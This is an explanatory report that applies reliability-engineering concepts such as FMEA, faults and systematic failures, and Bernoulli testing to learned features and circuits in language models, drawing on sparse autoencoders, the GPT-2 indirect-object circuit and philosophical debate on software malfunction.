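# What it means for a learned feature or circuit to fail

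## What do engineers mean by failure, and what are learned features and circuits?

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine how each part of a system could fail and how that failure would affect the whole. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the internal parts of trained neural networks do. Its researchers mostly report two kinds of parts, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents internally. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. An FMEA of a neural network would have to list these parts and describe how each one fails, but it is not obvious that they can fail. Features do not corrode as physical parts can, and reliability engineering has a technical definition of "failure" that may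 or may not apply to them.

### Failure, fault and error

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the international standards for electrical and electronic technology, defines the failure of an item as "loss of ability to perform as required" in its online vocabulary, Electropedia (*failure*, 2017). The definition in Electropedia's *failure* (2020) is similar but adds that a failure is an event, whereas a fault is a state. If a light bulb burns out at 9:15 on Tuesday, the failure happens at that moment, and the bulb has a fault until someone replaces it.

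In Electropedia's *fault* (2015), the IEC traces faults either to a failure of the item itself or to a deficiency at an earlier stage, such as specification, design or manufacture. A badly designed bulb can be faulty before anyone switches it on. An error, in Electropedia's *error* (2024), is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. A failure mode is the way a failure occurs, and engineers usually name it by the function lost. Electropedia's examples are a valve that "does not open" and software whose timeout comes earlier than required.

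Computer scientists use the same words for a causal chain. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. Many errors never affect the service users receive. A service can also fail while the system meets its specification, because the specification describes the intended function badly.

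A shutdown valve illustrates the chain from fault to error to failure. *Failures and failure analysis*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, describes one in a pipeline that feeds gas to a production plant. Hydraulic pressure holds the gate open. In an emergency, the control system releases the pressure and a spring drives the gate shut. Suppose the spring has snapped. The fault lies dormant for months because the valve is meant to be open anyway. When a fire breaks out, the control system releases the pressure, but the gate stays open. Its position is now wrong, which is an error in the state of the safety system. The failure is that gas keeps flowing towards the fire. If a second valve upstream had closed, the error would not have led to a failure.

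The two usages differ slightly on when this valve failed. By the IEC's definition, it failed when the spring snapped, because it then lost the ability to close. By the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, it failed at the time of the fire. Part of this difference is only about levels. Avižienis and colleagues treat every component as a system in its own right, so the snapping is a failure of the spring and, one level up, a fault in the valve. The definitions also differ on built-in defects. The IEC's word "loss" implies that the item once had the ability. Avižienis and colleagues require only that the service was correct just before the failure, so a system with a built-in defect can deliver correct service most of the time and fail whenever the defect becomes active. To cover both usages, "failure" can mean any event in which an item stops performing, or does not perform, a function required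 of it. A fault is then the state or defect that makes such an event possible, including a defect present since the item was made.

### The worksheet

The IEC's standard for the method is *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), numbered IEC 60812. The analysts first divide the item or process into elements and write down what each element is for and how well it has to do it. They then ask how each element could fall short, what the effects would be nearby and on the whole system, what could cause the shortfall, and how anyone would notice. They record this in a worksheet with one row per failure mode. Here is a row for the valve, with its columns listed vertically. The scores are invented for illustration, on scales from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst.

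| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Shutdown valve in the gas feed line |
| Function | Close and stop the gas within 10 seconds of the signal |
| Failure mode | Fails to close on command |
| Cause | Broken spring |
| Local effect | Gate stays open after the hydraulic pressure drops |
| System effect | Gas keeps feeding the plant during an emergency |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 7 (hidden until a test closure or a real emergency) |

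A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Analysts often multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, here 9 × 3 × 7 = 189, and use it to decide which rows need attention first.

The same valve needs more rows in the worksheet. *Failures and failure analysis* lists leakage through the closed gate, closing too slowly, failing to reopen, and the "spurious trip", in which the valve shuts without any signal. Engineers class a spurious trip as a safe failure because it puts nobody in danger from the gas, but they still record it in the worksheet, along with failure to shut on a signal. Each row also depends on the entry under "Function", so closing too slowly is a failure mode only because that entry sets a ten-second limit.

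### Random and systematic failures

The snapped spring is a random failure. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, uses an ISO technical report's definition of the term as a failure "occurring in a random way". A note adds that nobody can predict with certainty whether such a failure will occur, but its rate may be predictable. If 20 springs break among 1,000 valves over ten years of service, the rate is 0.002 per valve per year, and an engineer can use that figure in calculations without knowing which spring will break next.

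Suppose instead that the designer chose a spring too weak to push the gate across when the line is at full pressure. Every valve of that design will then stick whenever the pressure is high enough. This is a systematic failure, which Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015) defines as one that consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its wording from the functional safety standard IEC 61508, ties the failure "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate it. Fitting a new spring of the same type would not help. Under the conditions that cause it, the probability of failure is 1, so anyone can reproduce the failure by recreating them, and its frequency in practice depends on how often they arise.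 *Failures and failure analysis* counts software faults as a subclass of systematic faults.

The IEC defines the purpose of FMEA as establishing how items or processes might fail to perform their function, and its scope includes software and human action as well as hardware. The worked examples in the 2018 standard include ordering a drug from a pharmacy and a program that calculates blood sugar, neither of which wears out. Hardware engineers spend much of their time on rust and fatigue, and wear is a common cause of failure, but it is not part of the definition. Not everyone uses the word this way. The 2020 entry on failure excludes items that consist only of software, and there is a serious argument that something which always computes the same output from the same input cannot fail at all.

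### Activations, features and superposition

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it computes a list of 768 numbers and revises the list in 12 layers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP and 12 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. Heads and MLPs read from a running total called the residual stream and add their output back into it. At the end the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

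Looking for meaning in the activations one neuron at a time works poorly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many researchers now look for features in directions instead. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons. The idea is that the activation vector is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

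Directions also let a network represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which a single number h has to carry two features, f₁ and f₂, each either present (1) or absent (0). Let h = f₁ − f₂, and read a positive h as the first feature, a negative h as the second, and zero as neither. This reading is always correct when at most one feature is present. When both are present, h is 0, so they are misread as absent. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, this mistake occurs in one input in ten thousand. Two rare features can therefore share a dimension with few errors, but the same misreading recurs whenever both are present.

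This crosstalk is called interference. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so a reading along one picks up part of whatever is present along the others it overlaps with. Three directions in a plane, set 120 degrees apart, behave much like the pair on a line. If negative readings are set to zero, any one feature alone is read exactly, but all three at equal strength cancel out and look the same as no features. In toy models like these, the researcher chooses the features or can look up their directions, but in a trained language model nobody knows them beforehand. It is a hypothesis that such a model has features laid out as directions, and researchers have to estimate what they are.

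### The sparse autoencoder

The most popular tool for that estimate is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out its standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is one latent. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

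x̂ = Dz + c

Every column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, which pushes training toward having few latents active at once. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active latents.

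Suppose an autoencoder with three latents receives the activation x = (3, 4). Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder uses the same directions with offsets −4, −4 and −0.05. c is zero and λ is 0.1. The encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for the first latent, 4 − 4 = 0 for the second, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.05 = 4.95 for the third. After the ReLU, z = (0, 0, 4.95). The decoder returns 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96), which differs from x by 0.03 and 0.04. The reconstruction error is 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.95 = 0.495, and the loss is their sum, 0.4975.

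With z = (3, 4, 0), the decoder would have returned (3, 4) exactly, but the penalty would have been 0.7. The loss is lower with only one active latent, even though the copy is slightly wrong. With these decoder directions, no other values of the three latents give a lower loss on this activation.

Real SAEs are much bigger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activations, on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trace the approach to Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Huben and colleagues (2024), who applied it to small transformers and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Within about a year, researchers had scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which were frontier models then.

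### Feature, latent and label

A latent is part of the SAE and is at best an estimate of a feature, which is part of the model and would exist even if nobody had trained an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues use different letters for the two for that reason, but latents are commonly called features, which obscures the difference. The numerical example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the model had formed (3, 4) by adding three units of one feature to four units of another. The loss would still have been lowest with only the third latent active, so the SAE would have represented two features with one latent.

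The third item is the label, a short description such as "legal terminology" that a person or another language model writes after looking at the passages on which the latent is most active. The label can be wrong, because the latent may respond to any stiff, formal prose and have been active mostly on contracts only because the sample contained so many of them. Sharkey and colleagues treat decomposing a network, describing its components and validating the descriptions as separate steps, each with its own problems. Shi and colleagues point out that even when someone has described a feature well, the network may not use it.

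When someone reports that "the legal feature fired on a recipe", the fault could lie in any of three places. The model may have represented the recipe as legal text. The latent may have been active even though the model's legal feature was not. Or the latent may be tracking what it always tracks, under a label that is too narrow.

### Circuits and ablation

An SAE gives a list of parts but doesn't show how they work together, which is the subject of research on circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The result is early and the model was small even then, but researchers still test new methods on this circuit.

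The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One simple procedure is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but assigned the right name a mean probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts. How often the model fails depends on the prompts and on what counts as success.

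Researchers find out which components matter through ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing what changes. Replacing it with zero is crude, because later components may depend on the usual output as a kind of constant, and a zero then disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues therefore use the component's average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that there is a name at a given position, but not which name it is or that one of the names occurs twice.

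With ablations and a related technique that replaces the signal along one path at a time, they worked backwards from the output and arrived at 26 heads:

- Duplicate Token Heads look back from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads do the same job by another route, with the help of Previous Token Heads.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) bring that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
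- Name Mover Heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads also attend to names, but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this helps the model to hedge against costly mistakes.
- Backup Name Mover Heads do little of the copying until someone ablates the Name Movers.

Wang and colleagues expected performance to collapse when they ablated all the Name Movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. The last group, made up of eight other heads, compensated for the loss. The researchers guessed that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, had made the model robust to missing parts.

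"Backup" suggests a component that switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think this is mostly an illusion. They argue that a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that was counteracting the deleted component all along and now has less to counteract. So they gradually varied the upstream component's signal from its normal strength through zero to its opposite, and measured how much each later component contributed at every setting. A backup's contribution would stay flat up to some point and then rise, while a counteracting component's would change in a straight line. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counteracting the upstream component. The other three heads remain unexplained, but the result makes the backup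 explanation much less likely.

Researchers also use ablation to check whole circuits. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26 heads except the MLPs, and the remainder kept 87% of the logit difference. In a harder test, they removed more heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the logit difference fell similarly in both. It did for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two values differed by as much as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit is therefore missing something that the model can use when those heads are removed.

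The published circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences by whether the full model picked the right name, then compared its choices with those of the 26-head circuit, again with averages in place of everything else. When the model was right, the circuit made the same choice 99.5% of the time. When the model was wrong, the circuit agreed with it 15.2% of the time and otherwise gave the correct name. The circuit is therefore a good account of how GPT-2 small gets this task right, but a much poorer account of the errors whose causes an engineer would enter in the "Cause" column.

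## Can a deterministic function of its inputs fail?

A shutdown valve that closed last year but sticks today has changed, whereas a trained feature stays the same because the model's weights are fixed after training. The weights and the text together determine the feature's activation at any point in the text. If a feature for French does not activate on some French sentence today, it would not have activated on that sentence the day training ended, and it does not activate on it in any copy of the model. When the feature's output is right in one case and wrong in another, only the input differs.

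This suggests that a feature cannot fail, because failing means losing an ability, and the feature never had the ability to mark that sentence. Any fault in it was there from the start, which makes it a design error.

People make the same argument about ordinary software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that software does not corrode, fatigue or grow fungus, and that engineers who want a number for its reliability are unhappy to hear that it is either 1 or 0. Jean-Louis Boulanger wrote in a mailing-list thread that statistical evidence is impossible for software because "the failure is 1" (quoted in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, Bishop, 2015).

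The view that a deterministic function cannot fail involves two claims. One is that a wrong output from a deterministic system is not a failure, and philosophers have mostly argued about this claim. The other is the mathematical claim that a wrong output has no probability worth estimating, and reliability engineers have a short proof against it.

### Can software malfunction?

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) makes the most careful case against the idea that software can fail. It distinguishes types from tokens. A camera model is a type, and each individual camera of that model is a token. The paper then divides malfunction into two kinds.

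A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or less effective at its function than one can justifiably expect of tokens of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it sometimes doesn't start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks. But a cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if other guns of that model miss equally often.

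A misfunctioning artefact can do its job but has a bad side effect. One film camera took good pictures but overheated whenever its owner switched it on. A token misfunctions if it has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it and that normal tokens of the type lack. A whole type can misfunction too. One model of gas oven, sold without an adequate heat shield, cooked well but scorched the floor. We judge a type against other possible types that have the same function without the side effect. The side effect also has to be avoidable. Floridi and colleagues count a car's squeal as a misfunction because cars can run without squealing. They don't count its exhaust as one, at least while clean cars are hard to get at a similar price.

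For software, they take the type to be the compiled program and a token to be one copy of the executable file. They defend three theses:

1. A copy cannot dysfunction, because apart from the hardware it runs on it cannot be less reliable or effective than other copies.
2. A copy cannot misfunction on its own either, because there are no normal copies without the side effect.
3. A software type can misfunction, but only by comparison with another program, actual or possible, that does the same job without the side effect.

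Suppose a programmer means to multiply x by y but types a plus sign. Every copy of the program works as written, by adding, and the mistake is the programmer's. If the source code was right but a compiler mistranslated it, the malfunction is the compiler's, which is also software, so the same thesis applies to it. The example for the second thesis is a real 2008 patch for the online game *EVE Online*. The patch used the file name boot.ini, which the operating system already used for its start-up instructions, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the patch had this flaw, so there was no working copy to compare them with.

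For the third thesis, they imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types in English, then switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. If OpenOffice Writer has the same functions and does not restart, that version of Word misfunctions as a type. They accept even this only in a loose sense, because the cause is always an error in the design or the specification.

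Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends the argument to hardware. A logic gate built to compute AND could drift in its sensitivity to voltage until it computes OR. On his view, the gate has not computed wrongly, because it follows the rule that its new physical structure embodies. But he accepts that the gate may well be a malfunctioning component, which is enough for an engineer to record a failure in an FMEA worksheet.

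### The reply, and a case nobody designed

*Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) identifies and rejects two assumptions on which the argument depends. The first, "complete control", is that the engineer determines what the machine does through the software. But software is now so complex that no technique reliably finds every fault in it. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is one closed unit. In practice, creating and running it involves many people and other programs. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. In a short note on the paper, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have foreseen it.

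The first thesis also applies to a trained feature, such as the feature for French in a model that runs on a thousand servers. Every server holds the same weights, so no copy of the feature is less reliable than another. Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction by comparison with other tokens, so anything that people can copy exactly cannot be dysfunctional, however badly it works. But they also write that if no camera of a certain model could take pictures, one might call that camera model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. One could likewise compare this feature for French with features for French in other models.

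Their other conclusion, that the error is the designer's, fits a learned feature much less well. The programmer who typed a plus sign broke a specification, and anyone can find the plus sign in the code. But nobody wrote the feature for French. The developers chose an architecture, training text and a loss, and training found weights that made the loss small. If the network has only one dimension to spare, the single number that represents two rare features may be the best arrangement available, even though it gives the wrong result when both are present. It is then hard to say who made a mistake. If building such a narrow network counts as the mistake, then every limit of every model is a design error, and the term no longer helps anyone find a cause.

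Interference between features in a narrow network is like exhaust, not squeal, as long as a wider network would need far more resources. If a wider network became available that needed similar resources, the same interference would count as a malfunction, like squeal, even though nothing in the old network had changed.

The assumption of complete control is plainly false for a trained network, so this part of the reply is even stronger for features than for software. The assumption of self-containedness is less clearly false. Within a single pass through the model, the weights and the text alone determine the activation. But different people decide what text the model receives. One company writes the hidden instructions that precede the user's message, another runs the search tool that inserts documents, and either can make the feature wrong more often without changing the model.

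A wrong activation may still be a failure. The philosophers mostly disagree about what to blame, and engineers recognize design faults. The definition of failure adopted at the start of this report covers defects that an item has had since it was made. If a feature has a required function, which is a separate question, then its inability to detect some French sentences is a fault, and each missed activation on such a sentence is a systematic failure. In 1950, Alan Turing similarly distinguished errors of functioning, in which the machine does not carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* puts it, a correct machine still does not do the task people wanted from it. A feature with fixed weights on sound hardware can only make errors of conclusion.

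### A fixed function of a random input

Peter Ladkin, who works on computer system safety, answered Boulanger in the thread that Bishop quotes. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a fuller version of his answer.

Let d be an input and let Corr(d) be 1 if the output on d is right and 0 if it is wrong. Corr is a fixed function, so the failures are systematic. Now suppose that the inputs arrive at random, and that P(d) is the probability that the next one is d. Then Corr(d) is random as well, for the same reason that the square of a die roll is random although squaring is not. The probability that the next output is wrong is

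p = the sum of P(d) over all inputs d with Corr(d) = 0.

These inputs make up the failing region, and p is its share of the traffic, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

Suppose a company uses the feature for French to sort customer messages. The feature is correct on all text except French written entirely in capitals, on which it does not activate. At first customers write by email. Later the company adds a web form that converts some messages to capitals.

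| Kind of message | Feature's reading | Share of email | Share of web form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not French | Right | 79.95% | 75% |
| French, ordinary type | Right | 20% | 20% |
| French, all capitals | Wrong | 0.05% | 5% |
| **Failure probability p** | | **0.0005** | **0.05** |

The feature is the same in both columns, but it is wrong a hundred times as often on the web form. Its failure probability therefore depends on the input distribution as well as on the feature itself. Ladkin complains in the same thread that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 sets reliability targets for safety functions without ever mentioning the input distribution.

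If each message is also independent of the ones before it, the sequence of right and wrong readings is a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) describes this process as drawing balls from an urn. The urn holds a ball for every input the program has handled, with the input written on it. The ball is white if the output was right and black if it was wrong. Each trial consists of stirring the urn, drawing a ball, noting its colour and putting it back. The colour of each ball is fixed, but nobody can predict the colour of the next one drawn.

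The number of messages up to and including the first wrong reading, S, then has a geometric distribution. For S to equal k, there must be k − 1 right readings followed by a wrong one:

Prob(S = k) = (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p

The mean is 1/p, so the company waits on average 2,000 emails for the first wrong reading but only 20 web messages.

Ladkin says the only reasonable objection he has heard to the proof is that the inputs are not random. A locomotive runs on a fixed track, so its control system might seem to receive a predictable sequence of signals. He replies that ice, wind and the load make the inputs practically impossible to predict, and that the designer does not know which route the locomotive will take. On a Bayesian view, that ignorance is enough to treat the inputs as random. This is even easier to accept for a language model, because its developers do not know what users will type.

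### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the company wants the feature to be wrong on fewer than one message in a thousand. It tests the feature on n messages and finds no errors. How large must n be?

If the failure probability were exactly p, the chance of n right readings in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence, n has to be so large that this chance is at most 0.01:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

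For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.01) is −4.605, so n is about 4.6/p. For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05) = −2.996, and n is about 3/p. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the same figures, which at 99% confidence range from 46 clean trials for p = 0.1 to 46,000 for p = 0.0001.

With p = 0.001, the company needs about 4,600 messages without an error for 99% confidence, or 3,000 for 95%. It has to draw them at random from real traffic and have someone who reads French check every one. The figures do not depend on how varied the messages are. An anonymous reliability expert had claimed that they hold only if every input is equally likely, but Ladkin used the urn to show otherwise. The chance of drawing a black ball depends on the proportion of black balls, not on how the labels are spread among them.

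Here "99% confidence" means that a feature with p of 0.001 or worse would pass the test at most one time in a hundred. To conclude that this feature has a 99% chance of being better than that, which is how Ladkin and Littlewood gloss the phrase, one also needs a prior view of how good the feature is likely to be. If every value of p seems equally plausible beforehand, the required number of trials falls by only one.

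The test also often rejects good features. On email, the invented feature has p = 0.0005, half the error rate the company allows, yet it would get through 4,600 messages without an error only about one time in ten. To have a 90% chance of passing, a feature could be wrong on no more than about one message in 44,000. The company could decide in advance to tolerate one wrong reading, but would then need about 6,640 messages for the same confidence.

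### What the numbers assume

The weights have to stay fixed, because fine-tuning the model produces a new function with a new failing region, and the count restarts from zero.

Each output has to depend only on its own input. A feature's activation on a word depends on all the text before it, so the input includes that text as well as the word. Ladkin and Littlewood handle a similar problem, in programs that build up a memory and then reset, by treating everything that arrives between two resets as one input. By the same reasoning, a whole conversation counts as one trial. Checking the feature on 4,600 words from ten conversations therefore amounts to ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure are very little evidence that the feature is reliable.

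The testers have to notice every failure, which is hard for a feature because someone must know independently whether the property was present. If the testers miss half of the wrong readings at random, a run of 4,600 messages with no observed failures supports only p < 0.002.

Finally, the inputs in use have to follow the same distribution as the inputs in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on "identical" rather than "similar". In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating records contain no such combination, because nobody thought that maintenance belonged in them. A customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination will see failures that nobody could have predicted from the records. In practice, nobody can show that the two distributions are identical, but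 a small difference has a limited effect. If a share ε of the inputs moves from one kind to another, p can rise by at most ε, although ε is hard to know before the failures occur. The company's web form moved about 5% of the messages, and p rose by about 0.05.

An adversary removes the bound. Suppose a customer wants French messages to get past the feature and discovers the trick with capital letters. Every message from that customer then lies in the failing region, so p is 1 for this traffic. Ladkin makes the same point in the thread by putting all the probability on a single failing input, which leaves no chance of working correctly. Ladkin and Littlewood note that a malicious insider who knew how to switch on the maintenance mode could keep the software out of service almost continually.

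More testing of the same kind does not help much. A run of 4,600 messages without a failure, or of 4.6 million, puts an upper bound on how often ordinary customers are likely to send a failing input. It does not show how many failing inputs exist. Security against an adversary depends on whether there are any and, if so, how much work it takes to find one. A deliberate search for failing inputs gives some evidence about this, more than random sampling, which gives very little.

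### The objection from safety engineers

Not everyone in software safety accepts the Bernoulli model. IEC 61508 allows statistical evidence for software, but DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, warns against using failure rates for software as engineers do for hardware. Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C. They accept that a run of a program either succeeds or does not, but deny that the chance of success is the same each time.

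Their simplest example is a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. It works for the first 65,535 runs, but on the next the counter wraps around to zero and the output is wrong. A tester who stopped after 65,535 runs would have been very confident in a program that was certain to fail on its next run. In another example, a program mishandles 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have logged 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it would have failed the next day. They also mention hidden functions, such as the flight simulator inside Excel 97, and malicious code that waits years for its trigger.

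Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. Littlewood and Strigini also criticised the paper, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin is right about the mathematics. The program with the counter carries memory from one run to the next, and the one with the leap-day bug met no leap day in its test period. But Daniels and Tudor also make the practical complaint that people use the formulas where the conditions do not hold, and their critics share some of this concern. Ladkin and Littlewood had described a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, and could not see how anyone would show that the operating system's future inputs would match its past ones. Daniels and Tudor, in turn, allow that the model may suit a simple interlock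 with no memory.

A feature in a language model is more like the interlock than like the program with the counter. The model starts each new conversation from the same weights, so it has no counter to wrap around, provided that the surrounding product does not carry notes from one conversation to the next. The leap-day example is more worrying because people's language changes, and an event or a piece of slang that did not exist during the test can become common within a week. The Bernoulli model is therefore reasonable for a feature over a short period of stable use, but a poor basis for guarantees about next year.

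### When the same input gives a different output

The discussion so far has assumed that the same input always gives the same output, which is only nearly true on real machines. Bishop remarks that determinism becomes "tricky" once hardware is included. His example is a safety system that has to trip when a measured value exceeds a threshold. Close to the threshold, a tiny measurement error determines whether the system trips, and either response may be correct.

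Language models have a similar problem with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Each activation in a large model comes from sums with thousands of terms. The chips split these sums into parts, in a way that can depend on how many other users' requests they are processing. The same prompt can then produce slightly different activations on two runs. This usually has no visible effect, but it matters when a feature is close to the threshold for being active, or when two candidates for the next word are almost tied. Once one word differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the two answers can become very different.

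Hardware faults can do much more damage. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. A stray particle or a weak memory cell can flip one of these bits. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes a weight of 0.5 to about 0.504, while flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A flawed chip can also multiply certain numbers wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

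Some of these cases fit the Bernoulli model after a small change. Ladkin suggests splitting a program at the nondeterministic step and following each possible result, though he warns that the number of combinations can explode. In effect, each input d gets a probability q(d) of a wrong output in place of a Corr(d) of 0 or 1, and p becomes the sum of P(d) × q(d) over all inputs. Rounding differences that vary independently from run to run fit this description.

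A flipped bit in a stored weight changes the feature's failing region until someone reloads the model. This is a random failure, like a snapped spring. As an invented example, if harmful flips occurred once in a million machine-hours, a fleet of a thousand machines would have one about every six weeks. Because the damaged copy of the feature is worse than the others, even the strictest definition of failure applies. Floridi and colleagues would attribute this failure to the hardware, since their first thesis sets hardware aside. An engineer would record it in the worksheet either way, with the memory chip under "Cause". The effect on the whole model depends on how well it tolerates damaged parts.

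An engineer who finds a wrong activation can often tell these cases apart by rerunning the same input. If the error appears on every machine, it is systematic, and reloading the weights won't fix it. If it recurs on only one machine, that suggests a fault in the machine's memory or processor. If it comes and goes on healthy machines as the number of simultaneous requests changes, rounding is the likely cause, and the feature was probably close to its threshold on that input.

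## What is a feature supposed to do?

The shutdown valve has to close within ten seconds because an engineer set that requirement before anyone built the valve. Nobody set a requirement for the feature for French, and unless the feature has some function, none of its activations can be a failure.

The function could come from the training that produced the feature, from the feature's contribution to the rest of the network, or from the label that an analyst gave it. These usually agree, because a feature that is active on French text will tend to improve the model's predictions on French text and to get the label "text in French". They come apart on inputs like these:

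- An English menu lists "coq au vin". The feature is active, and the model correctly expects more French words.
- A sentence is in Catalan. The feature is active, and the model predicts the French word "et" where the Catalan text has "i".
- A French sentence is in capitals. The feature is inactive, and the model predicts the next word badly.

### What training selected it for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain this by history. Pumping helped ancestral animals survive, and that is why there are hearts today. The main attraction of this account, as *Malfunction Defended* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2016) describes it, is that even a heart that cannot pump has the function of pumping, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did.

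Training can take the place of natural selection here. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts both learning and natural selection among the stabilising processes behind functions. In gradient descent, the usual training method, each step changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. If a feature's stronger activation on French text would have improved the predictions at some step, that step strengthened the activation. Training changes a single network rather than selecting among rival features, but the finished feature is still there because of what its earlier versions did.

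By this standard, the activation on the menu is correct if the training text contained similar menus, because predicting French words there reduced the loss. The activation on Catalan is an error. The lack of activation on French in capitals is harder to judge. Earlier versions of the feature never activated on French in capitals either, so its history is consistent with training having selected it for activating on all French or only on French in ordinary type.

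Training also scores only the model's final output. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever imagine a customer whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a low credit score. The bank can explain that the final number is a credit score because the programmers trained the network to reproduce the scores of human assessors. But when she points to a neuron in the middle and asks what its output of 13,483 means, the bank replies that it means nothing by itself. A part can therefore get a selected function only indirectly, from how it helped the whole network. There may also be several histories that could determine this function. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that developers train language models in stages with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks outside those objectives.

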